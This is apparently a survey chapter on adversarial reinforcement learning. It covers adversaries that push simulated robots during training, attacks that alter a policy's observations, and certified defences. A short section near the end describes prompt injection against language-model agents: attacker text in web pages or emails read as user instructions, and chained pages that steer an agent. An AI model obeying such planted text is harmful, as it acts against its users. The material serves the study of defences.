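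The learned pushes make physical sense. In the InvertedPendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. If the pole is already tilting, the adversary pushes it further over. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay under it and may run out of track. Pushing the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

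### The force limit and conditional value at risk

Pinto and colleagues motivate the adversary with a measure of bad outcomes. Let ρ be the return of a policy in a simulator with randomly chosen physical parameters. The conditional value at risk at level α is

E[ρ | ρ ≤ *Q*_α(ρ)]

where *Q*_α(ρ) is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction α of simulators. In words, it is the policy's average return in the worst fraction α.

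Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators. One policy earns 5,000 in nine of them and 500 in the other, while a more careful policy earns 4,000 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 4,550. But its conditional value at risk at α = 20% is the average of its two worst results, 500 and 5,000, which is 2,750. The careful policy's is 4,000, so a designer using this measure would choose the careful policy.

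Finding the worst simulators by sampling takes many trials. Pinto and colleagues instead let the adversary create bad episodes, and they use its maximum force in place of the percentile α. A stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile, and training against an adversary with no force is ordinary training. The correspondence is loose because the adversary doesn't sample from a distribution of simulators, so a designer who wants to prepare for the worst 10% of floors can't look up the matching force.

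### What the 2017 experiments found

For each of five simulated tasks, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random starts. They did the same with plain TRPO as a baseline. The next table gives the average return of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes in training | Baseline | With adversary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
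| **InvertedPendulum** | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| **HalfCheetah** | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 | +6.9% |
| **Swimmer** | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| **Hopper** | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 | −0.7% |
| **Walker2D** | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8.0% |

In their abstract, Pinto and colleagues claim that the method outperforms the baseline even without the adversary. For the best policies, this is true in only two of the five tasks. They base the claim on the average over all 50 policies, which was higher with adversarial training in four tasks and equal in the fifth, InvertedPendulum. On Swimmer and Hopper, adversarial training raised the average but didn't improve the best policy, which suggests that the adversary mainly prevented bad training runs. That is useful to a designer who can do only a few runs, but it isn't evidence that adversarial training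 finds better policies.

In a later replication, *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), Dong, Hsu and colleagues found even less benefit from an adversary. They trained policies with TRPO and the same kind of forces, using ten random starts. In tests without disturbance, the normalised returns of policies trained with and without an adversary were 0.79 and 0.78 on Hopper, 0.72 and 0.77 on HalfCheetah, and 0.84 and 0.85 on Walker2D. Dong and colleagues write that, as Pinto and colleagues had found, training with adversaries helps even when test conditions match training, but their own figures for a single adversary don't show this.

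Pinto and colleagues mainly wanted policies that were robust to changed conditions. They varied the mass of the robot's torso, or of the pole in InvertedPendulum, and found that policies trained with an adversary performed better than the baseline. Changes in friction also hurt the baseline policies much more than the adversarially trained ones. When they varied mass and friction together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policies did better for most combinations. They left Swimmer out of these tests because neither change affects it much.

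They also trained a new adversary against each finished policy, an adaptive test that many defences for classifiers lacked. The policies trained with an adversary again did better. In Dong and colleagues' version of this test, training with one adversary raised the return from 0.42 to 0.54 on Hopper but made almost no difference on HalfCheetah (0.16 to 0.19) or Walker2D (0.36 to 0.34).

### Overfitting to one adversary

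A protagonist that learns to beat the adversary it trained against can still lose to others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops.

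A simple example shows why taking turns doesn't solve this. Suppose the wind *w* is +1 or −1 for a whole episode, the robot leans by *x*, and its loss is (*w* − *x*)². Against a wind of +1, the robot learns to lean by 1, which reduces its loss to 0. The adversary then switches to −1, which raises the loss to 4, so the robot learns to lean the other way, and the adversary switches back. Not leaning at all limits the loss to 1 in either wind. This is never the best response to a single fixed wind, but it is the best response to an adversary that chooses the wind by coin toss before each episode, since the expected loss is then 1 + *x*².

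The adversary has to choose the wind's direction at random once per episode, because a wind that changes at random at every step mostly cancels out. The policy networks common in this field draw fresh random noise at every step, so Vinitsky and colleagues argue that a single network can't represent a steady wind of unknown direction. They instead train several adversaries from different random starts and pick one at random for each episode.

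In tests by Vinitsky and colleagues, the adversary adds commands to the motors, up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum. They trained several protagonists this way, then tested each against its own adversaries and those from other training runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary did well against their own and very badly against those from other runs. Protagonists trained against three did well against all of them. Weaker adversaries could also explain this result, so they also tested the policies without an adversary, in simulations with changed physics.

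The next table gives the average returns over ten training runs. Ant is a four-legged robot. The validation tests scaled the torso's mass and the friction of the whole body. The held-out tests raised the friction of some body parts and lowered that of others. The last column is for domain randomisation, which trains a policy in simulators with randomly varied physics and no adversary.

| Test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
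|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper, validation** | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| **Hopper, held-out** | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| **HalfCheetah, validation** | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| **HalfCheetah, held-out** | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| **Ant, validation** | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| **Ant, held-out** | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

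Populations of adversaries help a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a single adversary can reduce robustness, but their evidence is a 7% drop in one Hopper test. In the other Hopper test, a single adversary almost doubled the return.

On Hopper, the held-out return peaked at three adversaries and then roughly declined as Vinitsky and colleagues increased the number to eleven, perhaps because they kept the total amount of training fixed, so each adversary got less of it. They say they have no compelling theoretical explanation of why populations of adversaries help.

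They suggest that Pinto and colleagues got better results with one adversary because they chose by hand where it could push. A replication by Dong and colleagues casts some doubt on this, since it used the same kind of forces and still found little benefit on two of three robots.

Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of several adversaries differently. They prove that a protagonist facing the worst of several freely learning adversaries has the same optimal policy as one facing a single optimal adversary, so adding adversaries can only make the worst disturbance easier to find. For example, if a randomly chosen adversary has a 10% chance of being almost as harmful as the worst one, then 29 of them give a 95% chance that at least one is. Another of their theorems gives a minimum size for a set of sufficiently different adversaries but no maximum, so it doesn't support their conclusion that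 a small set is enough.

Their method, adversarial herding, trains the protagonist on its average return against the worst *k* of *m* adversaries. This average is the conditional value at risk at level *k*/*m*, the same measure that Pinto and colleagues started from. The method is meant to keep the protagonist from becoming too cautious. If an adversary can give a simulated helicopter physically impossible properties, a controller trained only for the worst case will sacrifice real performance to prepare for them. Vinitsky and colleagues' method is the special case in which *k* equals *m*.

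Against new adversaries trained to defeat each finished policy, herding got returns of 0.84 on Hopper, 0.52 on HalfCheetah and 0.68 on Walker2D. Vinitsky and colleagues' method, which averages over a population, got 0.70, 0.24 and 0.34. Averaging over a population can also do harm, since their method got only 0.43 on undisturbed Walker2D, half the return of any other method in the comparison.

### When the adversary destabilises training

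Knocking a robot over is often easier than keeping it upright. Zhai, Luo and colleagues warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) that, on systems that are hard to stabilise, too strong an adversary can bias the training data and even reduce the final policy's robustness. Pinto and colleagues had already noted that very large forces make learning unstable.

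Training in turns can fail even on a system with one state variable. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied a linear system of the same type as the cart, but unstable without control. At each step its state is multiplied by

2.7 + 0.45*K* + 0.15*L*

where *K* is the controller's feedback and *L* the adversary's. (In their sign convention, a helpful *K* is negative.) The system is stable if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The cost adds up the squared state and the squared control, and subtracts 2.0736 times the squared disturbance, a penalty that plays the role of γ² in H-infinity control.

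With *K* = −4.6 and no adversary, the multiplier is 0.63 and the system is stable. If training holds *K* fixed and improves the adversary, the total cost from a starting state of 1 rises from 37 at *L* = 0 to 51 at *L* = 1 and 103 at *L* = 2. It grows without limit as *L* approaches 2.47, where the multiplier reaches 1. The adversary has no finite best response, and training it makes the system unstable. A controller that works well without disturbances can therefore be a bad starting point for this training.

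Starting with a more robust controller doesn't solve the problem. With *K* = −6.6, the adversary has a best response, *L* = −2.56. If training then holds this *L* fixed and improves the controller, the cost falls from 54 at the start to 12 at *K* = −5 and −54 at *K* = −3, and the system becomes unstable at about *K* = −2.92. The cost becomes negative because the adversary's penalty is subtracted from it. This penalty grows with the state, so the controller can reduce its total cost without limit by letting the state grow.

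In the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, the initial controller must satisfy the H-infinity bound at the level the penalty sets. If it doesn't, a separate procedure first adjusts it to lower its worst-case ratio. The program then trains the adversary to its best response before every small step of the controller. They prove that this keeps the controller within the bound throughout and converges to the equilibrium. In their simulations, simpler schedules also worked often, but not always, when the initial controller satisfied the bound.

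These failures don't prove that alternating training must fail on Walker2D. Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so the protagonist can't gain reward from the adversary's penalty. But if the cap is too high, the adversary can still make the task impossible.

A designer who uses a penalty instead has to choose its weight. In an earlier method, Lee and Lee adjusted the weight during training. Their 2026 ratio method needs no weight. If *J*₁ is the total cost and *J*₂ the total disturbance energy, its adversary follows the gradient of log(*J*₁/*J*₂):

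∇*J*₁/*J*₁ − ∇*J*₂/*J*₂

If the adversary makes every push 10% stronger, the energy rises by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than 21%. When a linear system like the cart starts at its mark, the cost also rises by 21%. The adversary then gains nothing from pushing harder and can improve only the timing and direction of its pushes.

On the cart with a two-link pole, the ratio method had about half the cost of Pinto and colleagues' method under a constant force of 4 (2.63 versus 5.13). At a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5, the two methods' costs were 7.29 and 8.01, and the pole fell in 78% of episodes even with the ratio method. With no force but changed link masses, the ratio method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a heavy upper link on a light lower one, it did worse than every method except Pinto and colleagues'.

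Lee and Lee also trained an ordinary learner under random forces. On the two-link pole, this learner did better than Pinto and colleagues' method at forces up to 2 and with most changes in mass. So training against a learned adversary isn't always better than training under random forces, although the whole approach is based on the assumption that it is. The ratio method did better than the learner trained under random forces at every force level, but its overall advantage in the mass tests could be due to chance.

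### What a disturbance can stand for

A policy that withstands every push within a limit is ready for a change in mass or friction only if some permitted push has the same effect. This is especially doubtful when the adversary acts through the robot's own motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines a decision process in which the robot carries out a mixture of two commands, the protagonist's *a* and the adversary's *w*:

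(1 − α)*a* + α*w*

When α = 0, this is an ordinary decision process. In general, the best policy is stochastic, as in the wind example. In a second version, the adversary's command replaces the protagonist's with probability α.

With α = 0.1, the adversary can imitate a motor that has lost half its strength only if 0.9*a* + 0.1*w* = 0.5*a*, or *w* = −4*a*. If commands range from −1 to 1, the protagonist's command can then be at most a quarter of the maximum, so a robot trained this way never practises a hard push-off with motors that weak. There are also disturbances the adversary can't imitate at any α. If it shares the cart's motor, for example, it can't reproduce a gust on the pole, because the motor moves the pole only by moving the cart.

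Vinitsky and colleagues use a similar adversary, and they concede that it may be unable to represent the changes in mass and friction that they test. The improvement in those tests is therefore an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theory of the game.

Domain randomisation avoids the problem by varying the physical parameters themselves. Before each episode, the program draws values for mass, friction and other parameters from ranges the designer chose, and the policy learns to maximise its average return. Since each draw describes a complete simulator, the parameters stay linked. The earlier two-state robot would learn to walk if it were trained on randomly chosen floors, whereas the rectangular worst case made it creep.

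Domain randomisation has the disadvantages that someone has to know which parameters matter, and that a good average can hide bad cases. In Vinitsky and colleagues' tests, it had the highest return on Hopper and Ant but did much worse than ordinary training on HalfCheetah. When friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 of normal, the policy learned to run well on slippery ground and badly elsewhere. When the range was 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method. The training conditions exactly matched the validation test both times, so the failure with the lower range must come partly from the training process.

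Lee and Lee's results for a single pole show how much the ranking depends on the test. The table gives costs averaged over 20 training runs; lower is better.

| Training method | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| **Random forces** | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| **Domain randomisation** | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| **Learned adversary (Pinto and colleagues)** | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
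| **Adversary's command mixed in** | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| **Adversary's command sometimes substituted** | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| **Cost-to-disturbance ratio** | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomisation, which varied the masses in training, did best when the masses changed and worst under a strong force. Pinto and colleagues' method did best under that force, though ordinary training was almost as good. On this evidence, randomising the masses is the better choice when loads will vary, while training with an adversary adds little protection against steady winds on a task this easy. None of the tests used an adversary against the finished policy, so they don't measure resistance to attack.

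### A test on a real robot

All the results described so far come from simulators. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, trained a policy in simulation to turn an object 180 degrees with a robotic claw, then ran it on a real claw. During training, the adversary added its own commands to the joints, scaled to at most 0.6 of the protagonist's range.

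Tests on the real claw added either random noise or a trained adversary's commands to the joints, with 50 trials for each condition. With random noise at full amplitude, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 92% of trials and an ordinary one in 38%. With the adversary's commands at an amplitude of 0.5, about the strength used in training, the success rates were 86% and 2%, respectively. At 0.8, well above the training limit, they were 4% and 0%.

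With no added disturbance, both policies succeeded every time. The real claw differed from the simulated one in friction, wear and much else, but not enough to make either policy fail. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training protects against disturbed motor commands, but it provides no evidence on whether such training helps a policy trained in simulation work in reality, which was Pinto and colleagues' original question.

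### Which guarantees survive

At an exact equilibrium, the protagonist earns at least the equilibrium return against every adversary within the limit. Neural networks trained in turns may stop far from an equilibrium, in which case the protagonist's return at the end of training doesn't guarantee how well it will do against other adversaries. When Vinitsky and colleagues swapped in different adversaries, these defeated the protagonists while obeying the same limit as the originals.

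Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear systems with linear feedback, assuming exact gradients. Under those conditions the guarantee is strong, because the controller also withstands nonlinear disturbances. In practice, a learning program has to estimate the gradients from trials, and Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work. Lee and Lee claim no formal guarantee for their ratio method.

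Training an adversary against a finished neural-network policy gives only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return, because a better adversary might reduce the return further. The 0.84 that Dong and colleagues measured on Hopper is such a bound. An engineer who buys a robot needs a lower bound, which is a level the return will not fall below.

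## Altering what a trained policy observes

The adversaries that trained Walker2D pushed the robot or interfered with its motors, which changed how it moved. An attacker can instead alter only the robot's sensor readings, so that its policy responds to a state the robot isn't in. Such attacks are the closest counterpart to evasion in spam filtering, and the first ones used methods from work on image classifiers.

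### The first attacks on game-playing policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three algorithms: deep Q-networks, TRPO, and A3C, which learns from several copies of a game at once. Each policy saw the last four screens, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. The attacker altered every input with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises a loss *L*:

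δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear, which makes it quick but only approximate. Game screens, unlike labelled images, don't come with a correct answer, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's preferred action is the right one. They used a loss that rises as the policy becomes less likely to choose that action.

In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 disappears when a program stores the screen in that format. Nobody could see the change, but an attacker couldn't deliver it through a camera or a saved picture and would need access to the numbers just before they enter the network.

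Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot did even more damage for the same ε. The ℓ₁ limit on these attacks was ε times the number of pixels. For four screens and ε = 0.001, that is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

Deep Q-network policies were the most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues also tried substitute attacks. These did less damage, especially when the attacker didn't know the training algorithm, but they still lowered scores considerably in most games.

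### When to strike

An attacker who alters every screen is more likely to be discovered than one who alters only a few. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested several attack schedules on a Pong policy. Altering every tenth screen did little harm. Computing a new change every tenth screen and reusing it on the screens in between did as much harm as computing one for every screen. This saves the attacker work but doesn't make the attack less conspicuous, because every screen is still altered.

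In another schedule, the attacker altered a screen only when the policy's own value function gave an estimate above a threshold, meaning that the policy was close to scoring. This was much more effective than altering every tenth screen, and took about 120 alterations per game compared with 125.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attack by how much the policy cared about its choice. An episode of *L* steps allows 2ᴸ schedules, far too many to search, so they used a simple rule. The attacker strikes in state *s* if

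max over *a* of π(*a*|*s*) − min over *a* of π(*a*|*s*) ≥ threshold

In Pong, the gap is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when it is far away. When the attacker acts, he looks for a change of at most about 0.007 per pixel that makes the policy choose the action it ranked lowest. The earlier result, that a quarter of the alterations did the full damage, is an average over five games.

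The gap measures how strongly a policy prefers one action, but that preference can be strong even when the choice hardly affects the return. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measure the effect on return more directly. They train an auxiliary policy that replaces the victim's action with a random one in a limited number of states, and reward it for lowering the victim's return. The states it picks are the critical ones. Their attacker can't alter observations, however, and uses the critical states to train an opponent that acts in the same environment.

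Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the victim to a particular state. A video-prediction network estimates what the screen would look like after each of 2,000 random action sequences. The attacker refines the most promising sequences, picks the best, and alters the current screen so that the victim takes the first action in that sequence. The attacker then plans again from the new screen. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of attempts in three of the five games when the target was fewer than 40 steps ahead. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the screen harder to predict.

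### The state-adversarial decision process

These attacks choose each alteration by a rule of thumb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to define the best possible attack. This process adds to an ordinary decision process a set *B*(*s*) of observations that the attacker may substitute when the true state is *s*. The attacker sees *s* and shows the policy some ŝ from *B*(*s*). The policy draws its action from π(·|ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state.

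For a robot, *B*(*s*) usually contains every reading that differs from the true one by at most ε in each component.

If the policy is fixed, its value under the best attack satisfies a recursion much like the one for a robust Markov decision process:

*V*(*s*) = min over ŝ in *B*(*s*) of E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)], with *a* drawn from π(·|ŝ)

An attacker who alters what a trained policy observes faces an ordinary decision process, in which the actions are the observations he shows the policy. This is a special case of a result by McMahan and colleagues. An optimal attack exists when the states are finite, and the attacker never needs to randomise.

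In a robust Markov decision process, nature chooses among transition probabilities directly, whereas an attacker who alters observations can only make the policy act as it would in some other state. The harm the attacker can do therefore depends on the policy. If the policy acts the same way in every state, altering its observations has no effect.

### Why planning pays

Suppose a robot walks along a three-lane path with a wall on one side and a drop on the other. The attacker can shift the robot's reading of its lane by one. The robot normally walks in the middle lane for a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

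- In the middle lane, a reading of "edge" makes it swerve into the wall and bounce back to the middle, for a reward of 0.5.
- In the middle lane, a reading of "wall" makes it drift to the edge lane, for a reward of 0.9.
- In the edge lane, a correct reading makes it return to the middle, for a reward of 0.9.
- In the edge lane, a reading of "middle" makes it walk straight on. The path bends there, so it falls and earns nothing from then on.

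| Attack | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | The robot stays in the middle lane | 10 |
| **Lowest immediate reward** | It hits the wall at every step | 5 |
| **Planned** | It drifts to the edge, then falls | 0.9 |

The myopic attacker prefers the wall because 0.5 is less than 0.9. The planning attacker accepts doing less harm now in order to put the robot where the next false reading will make it fail.

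Consulting the robot's value function doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Without attacks, the middle lane is worth 10 and the edge lane 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. Swerving therefore seems to leave the robot with 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and drifting with 0.9 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 9.81. An attacker who compares these figures still chooses the wall, because they are calculated as if the robot will get correct readings from the next step on, whereas the edge lane is worth nothing under the best attack.

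In a second paper from the same group, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such a planner to attack simulated robots. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the readings. A program then clips the change to the permitted range. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning over many episodes, which requires the victim's rewards but not its weights or gradients.

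Their victims learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. The next table compares the learned attacker with robust Sarsa, the strongest attack in the 2020 paper. Robust Sarsa estimates the value of each action assuming no later attacks.

| Robot | Limit per reading | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper** | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
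| **Walker2D** | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| **Ant** | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |

The limits apply to normalized readings. Robust Sarsa made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, while the learned attacker made them run backwards. The learned attacker had a smaller advantage on Hopper and Walker2D, perhaps because a robot on one or two legs is easy to topple without much planning.

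### Why there may be no optimal policy

In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state, and it needs neither memory nor chance. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this fails when an attacker controls the observations. Their example has three states and two actions:

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| **S1** | Reward 0 | Go to S2, reward 1 |
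| **S2** | Reward 1 | Go to S3, reward 0 |
| **S3** | Reward 1 | Go to S1, reward 0 |

The transition probabilities in the paper's appendix don't match its results, so the table gives the version that does. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show any state as any other. Without an attack, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which gives every state a value of 100. Under attack, the same policy earns no reward, because the attacker shows S2 when the state is S1, and S1 when the state is S2 or S3.

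| Policy under the best attack | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best policy without attacks** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always stay** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Always move** | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| **Toss a coin** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No stationary policy, meaning one that responds only to the current observation, is best from every state. A policy that was best from every state would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S2 and S3, so it would have to stay whatever it observed. Otherwise the attacker could show it an observation that sometimes makes it move. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1, where tossing a coin earns 50.

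If the designer knows how likely each starting state is, and there are finitely many states and actions, there is still a best stationary policy for that distribution. Memory can also help. For example, a robot that knows it starts in S1 can move once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever the attacker shows it.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a robot in a small grid with traps, where an attacker could shift the robot's observed position by one cell. The ordinary policy repeatedly walked into a trap, even though it was an exact table rather than a neural network. A controller with eight internal memory states earned an almost perfect reward against the same attacker, but the attacker could not adapt to the new controller.

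### Penalising sudden changes of action

Adversarial training works for image classifiers, but simply training policies on altered observations failed for simulated robots. In experiments from 2020, a Hopper policy trained with altered observations in half of its steps earned a reward of 174 when it was not under attack, compared with 3,168 for a policy trained normally.

Zhang and colleagues proposed penalising the policy for acting differently on similar observations. Their justification is a bound on the harm an attacker can do. Let *D* be the largest total variation distance between π(·|*s*) and π(·|ŝ), meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions, over all states and permitted alterations. Then the best attack lowers the value of any state by at most

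2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × *r*ₘₐₓ × *D*

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward in absolute terms. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *D* is about 19,800 times *r*ₘₐₓ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 100, so the bound is informative only when *D* is below about 0.005. It motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee much about a trained policy.

For PPO, the penalty is the squared difference between the policy's average actions on the true observation and on the worst permitted one, scaled by the policy's randomness. Finding the worst observation requires a search at every training state. An ordinary gradient search can't start from the true observation because the difference and its slope are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or use a convex relaxation, a simplified model of the network that gives an upper limit on the difference.

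On Hopper, the relaxation version still earned a return of 3,704 without an attack, and it raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 733 to 1,224. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary deep Q-network dropped from 21 to −21 when the attacker could change each pixel by one grey level. With the penalty, it still scored 21 under the same attack.

These tests were partly adaptive, since the attacks used the finished policy's gradients and robust Sarsa learned new action values for each policy, but none of the attacks planned ahead. The learned attacker introduced in 2021 reduced the return of a penalised Ant policy to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under robust Sarsa.

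### Training with a learned attacker

A smooth policy can still follow a bad plan, as the table-based robot did among the traps. Zhang and colleagues therefore alternated between training the policy and training an attacker, much as Pinto and colleagues did with an attacker that applied forces. They also tried policies with an LSTM, a network component that carries information from earlier steps.

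The table gives their results for Walker2D, where the attacker can change each reading by at most 0.05. They trained 21 policies with each method and report the one with median robustness. The last column gives that policy's average return under the most harmful of six types of attack, which include learned attackers trained against it.

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|
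| **PPO** | 4,472 | 1,086 |
| **PPO with memory** | 2,785 | 1,259 |
| **Earlier attack during training** | 4,058 | 733 |
| **Smoothness penalty** | 4,487 | 2,908 |
| **Learned attacker** | 3,138 | 2,213 |
| **Learned attacker and memory** | 3,920 | 3,219 |
| **Learned attacker, memory and penalty** | 3,842 | 3,239 |

Memory hardly helped on its own but helped a lot when combined with a learned attacker. It is uncertain whether the last two methods beat the smoothness penalty on this robot, because returns under attack varied by about 1,000 between episodes. The evidence for combining the penalty, memory and a learned attacker is stronger on other robots. On HalfCheetah, the combination had a return of 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 with one, compared with 3,632 and 3,028 for the penalty alone. On Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, a learned attacker and memory gave a return of only 716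 under attack, and adding the penalty raised this to 3,765.

This evaluation was adaptive and far more thorough than the 2017 tests, but it still gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. The 2020 paper lists a Walker2D policy with the same penalty and the same undisturbed return of 4,487, but an attacked return of 2,076. If it is the same policy, the later search missed a much stronger attack. The theory behind the learned attacker also assumes a victim without memory. Against a policy with an LSTM, the best attack may depend on the policy's memory as well as the robot's current state.

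### What a certificate covers

Convex relaxation can sometimes prove that no permitted alteration changes the policy's action in a given state. Zhang and colleagues report the share of a deep Q-network's actions in an episode that they could certify this way. One Pong policy scored a perfect 21 under attack even though they could certify none of its actions, so the lack of a certificate doesn't show that an attack exists.

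An attacker can't alter an episode in which every action has a certificate. But a 99% certification rate over 1,000 steps leaves ten actions uncertified. If the attacker changes even one of them, the robot may enter states that the test never visited, and the certificates for the rest of the original episode no longer apply.

Policy smoothing certifies the outcome of the whole episode instead. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before acting on it. Suppose the attacker's changes δ₁, δ₂, … satisfy Σ‖δₜ‖² ≤ *B*². Each change shifts the centre of the noise by δₜ, which makes the distribution of that observation differ from the original by ‖δₜ‖²/2σ² in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. These divergences add up over the episode to at most *B*²/2σ². Pinsker's inequality then limits the effect on any outcome:

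P(success under attack) ≥ P(success without attack) − *B*/2σ

If a robot crosses a room in 95% of trials with noise added to its readings, and the attack limit *B* is 0.2σ, it will succeed in at least 85% of trials under any attack within that limit. This holds for both planned and adaptive attacks, as long as the attacker can't see the noise before choosing a change. The certificate applies to the policy with noise, which may perform worse than the original, and the 95% is an estimate from trials.

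The limit applies to the whole episode, so the certificate is weak against an attacker who alters every reading. In the Hopper tests, the attacker could change each of 11 readings by 0.075, which is a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25 per step, or 7.9 over 1,000 steps. To keep the loss in success probability below ten percentage points, the noise level σ would have to be about 39, on a scale where readings normally vary by about 1. Tighter bounds exist, but even a third of that noise would obscure the readings.

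### Attacks weaker than the worst case

Defending a policy can lower its reward when nobody attacks. On Walker2D with no attack, the policy with all three defences received 630 less reward than plain PPO, but it received 2,153 more under the strongest attack. If each episode has either no attack or the strongest one, the defended policy is better only when more than about 23% of episodes are attacked. Many attacks will be weaker than the strongest one, because attackers have trouble getting at the sensors or lack the resources to train a good attack.

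Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, keep several policies and choose among them during use. They measure success by regret, which is the total return of the best single policy in hindsight minus the return the agent collected. An agent with low regret does nearly as well as a fast policy if attacks are rare, and nearly as well as a cautious one if they are common.

They prove that no method can efficiently guarantee low regret against every possible policy, even if the attacker has only two options in each state. Their proof relies on the attacker confusing states with very different consequences, so the result may not apply when alterations are small and similar states behave similarly. With a finite list of *N* policies, the problem becomes manageable. The agent draws a policy at random for each episode and gives more weight to those that have earned more. If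 rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has *H* steps, its average regret after *T* episodes is at most

2*H* √(*N* log *N* / *T*)

With five policies, the bound is 18% of the maximum return after 1,000 episodes and about 6% after 10,000. It holds even if the attacker changes tactics between episodes, but it may shrink too slowly for a robot that breaks when it falls.

Liu and colleagues build the short list of policies during training by repeatedly looking for a policy to add that does better against some attacker than any mixture of those already on it. They prove that a finite list can be as good as the set of all policies, though some problems require a long one. In simulated robot tasks, they report better returns than earlier defences, both with and without attacks.

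### When the observation is text

An agent built on a language model reads web pages, emails and documents, and acts by writing messages or operating other software. Outsiders write much of what it reads, so an attacker can include a sentence that the agent may treat as an instruction from its user. The model of small, bounded changes fits these attacks poorly. No natural ε separates harmless text from harmful text, since one added word can reverse the meaning of a page, and someone who controls a page can usually write as much as he likes. Certificates for small changes in sensor readings therefore do not cover these attacks, which are more like a spammer adding words to an email than an invisible change to a Pong screen. The agent's observation may also be accurate, because the attacker has changed the page itself and the agent has read it correctly. A more realistic threat model would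 state which parts of the input outsiders can write and which actions the agent may take after reading them. Planning can still help the attacker, because an early message can lead the agent to a page where a later one does the damage.

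## Opponents that defeat a policy by how they act

An attacker who can't alter a robot's sensor readings may still be able to put a robot they control in front of it. An adversarial policy controls such an opponent and is trained to make one particular victim policy fail. It can take only the actions available to any opponent, so the victim observes only real events.

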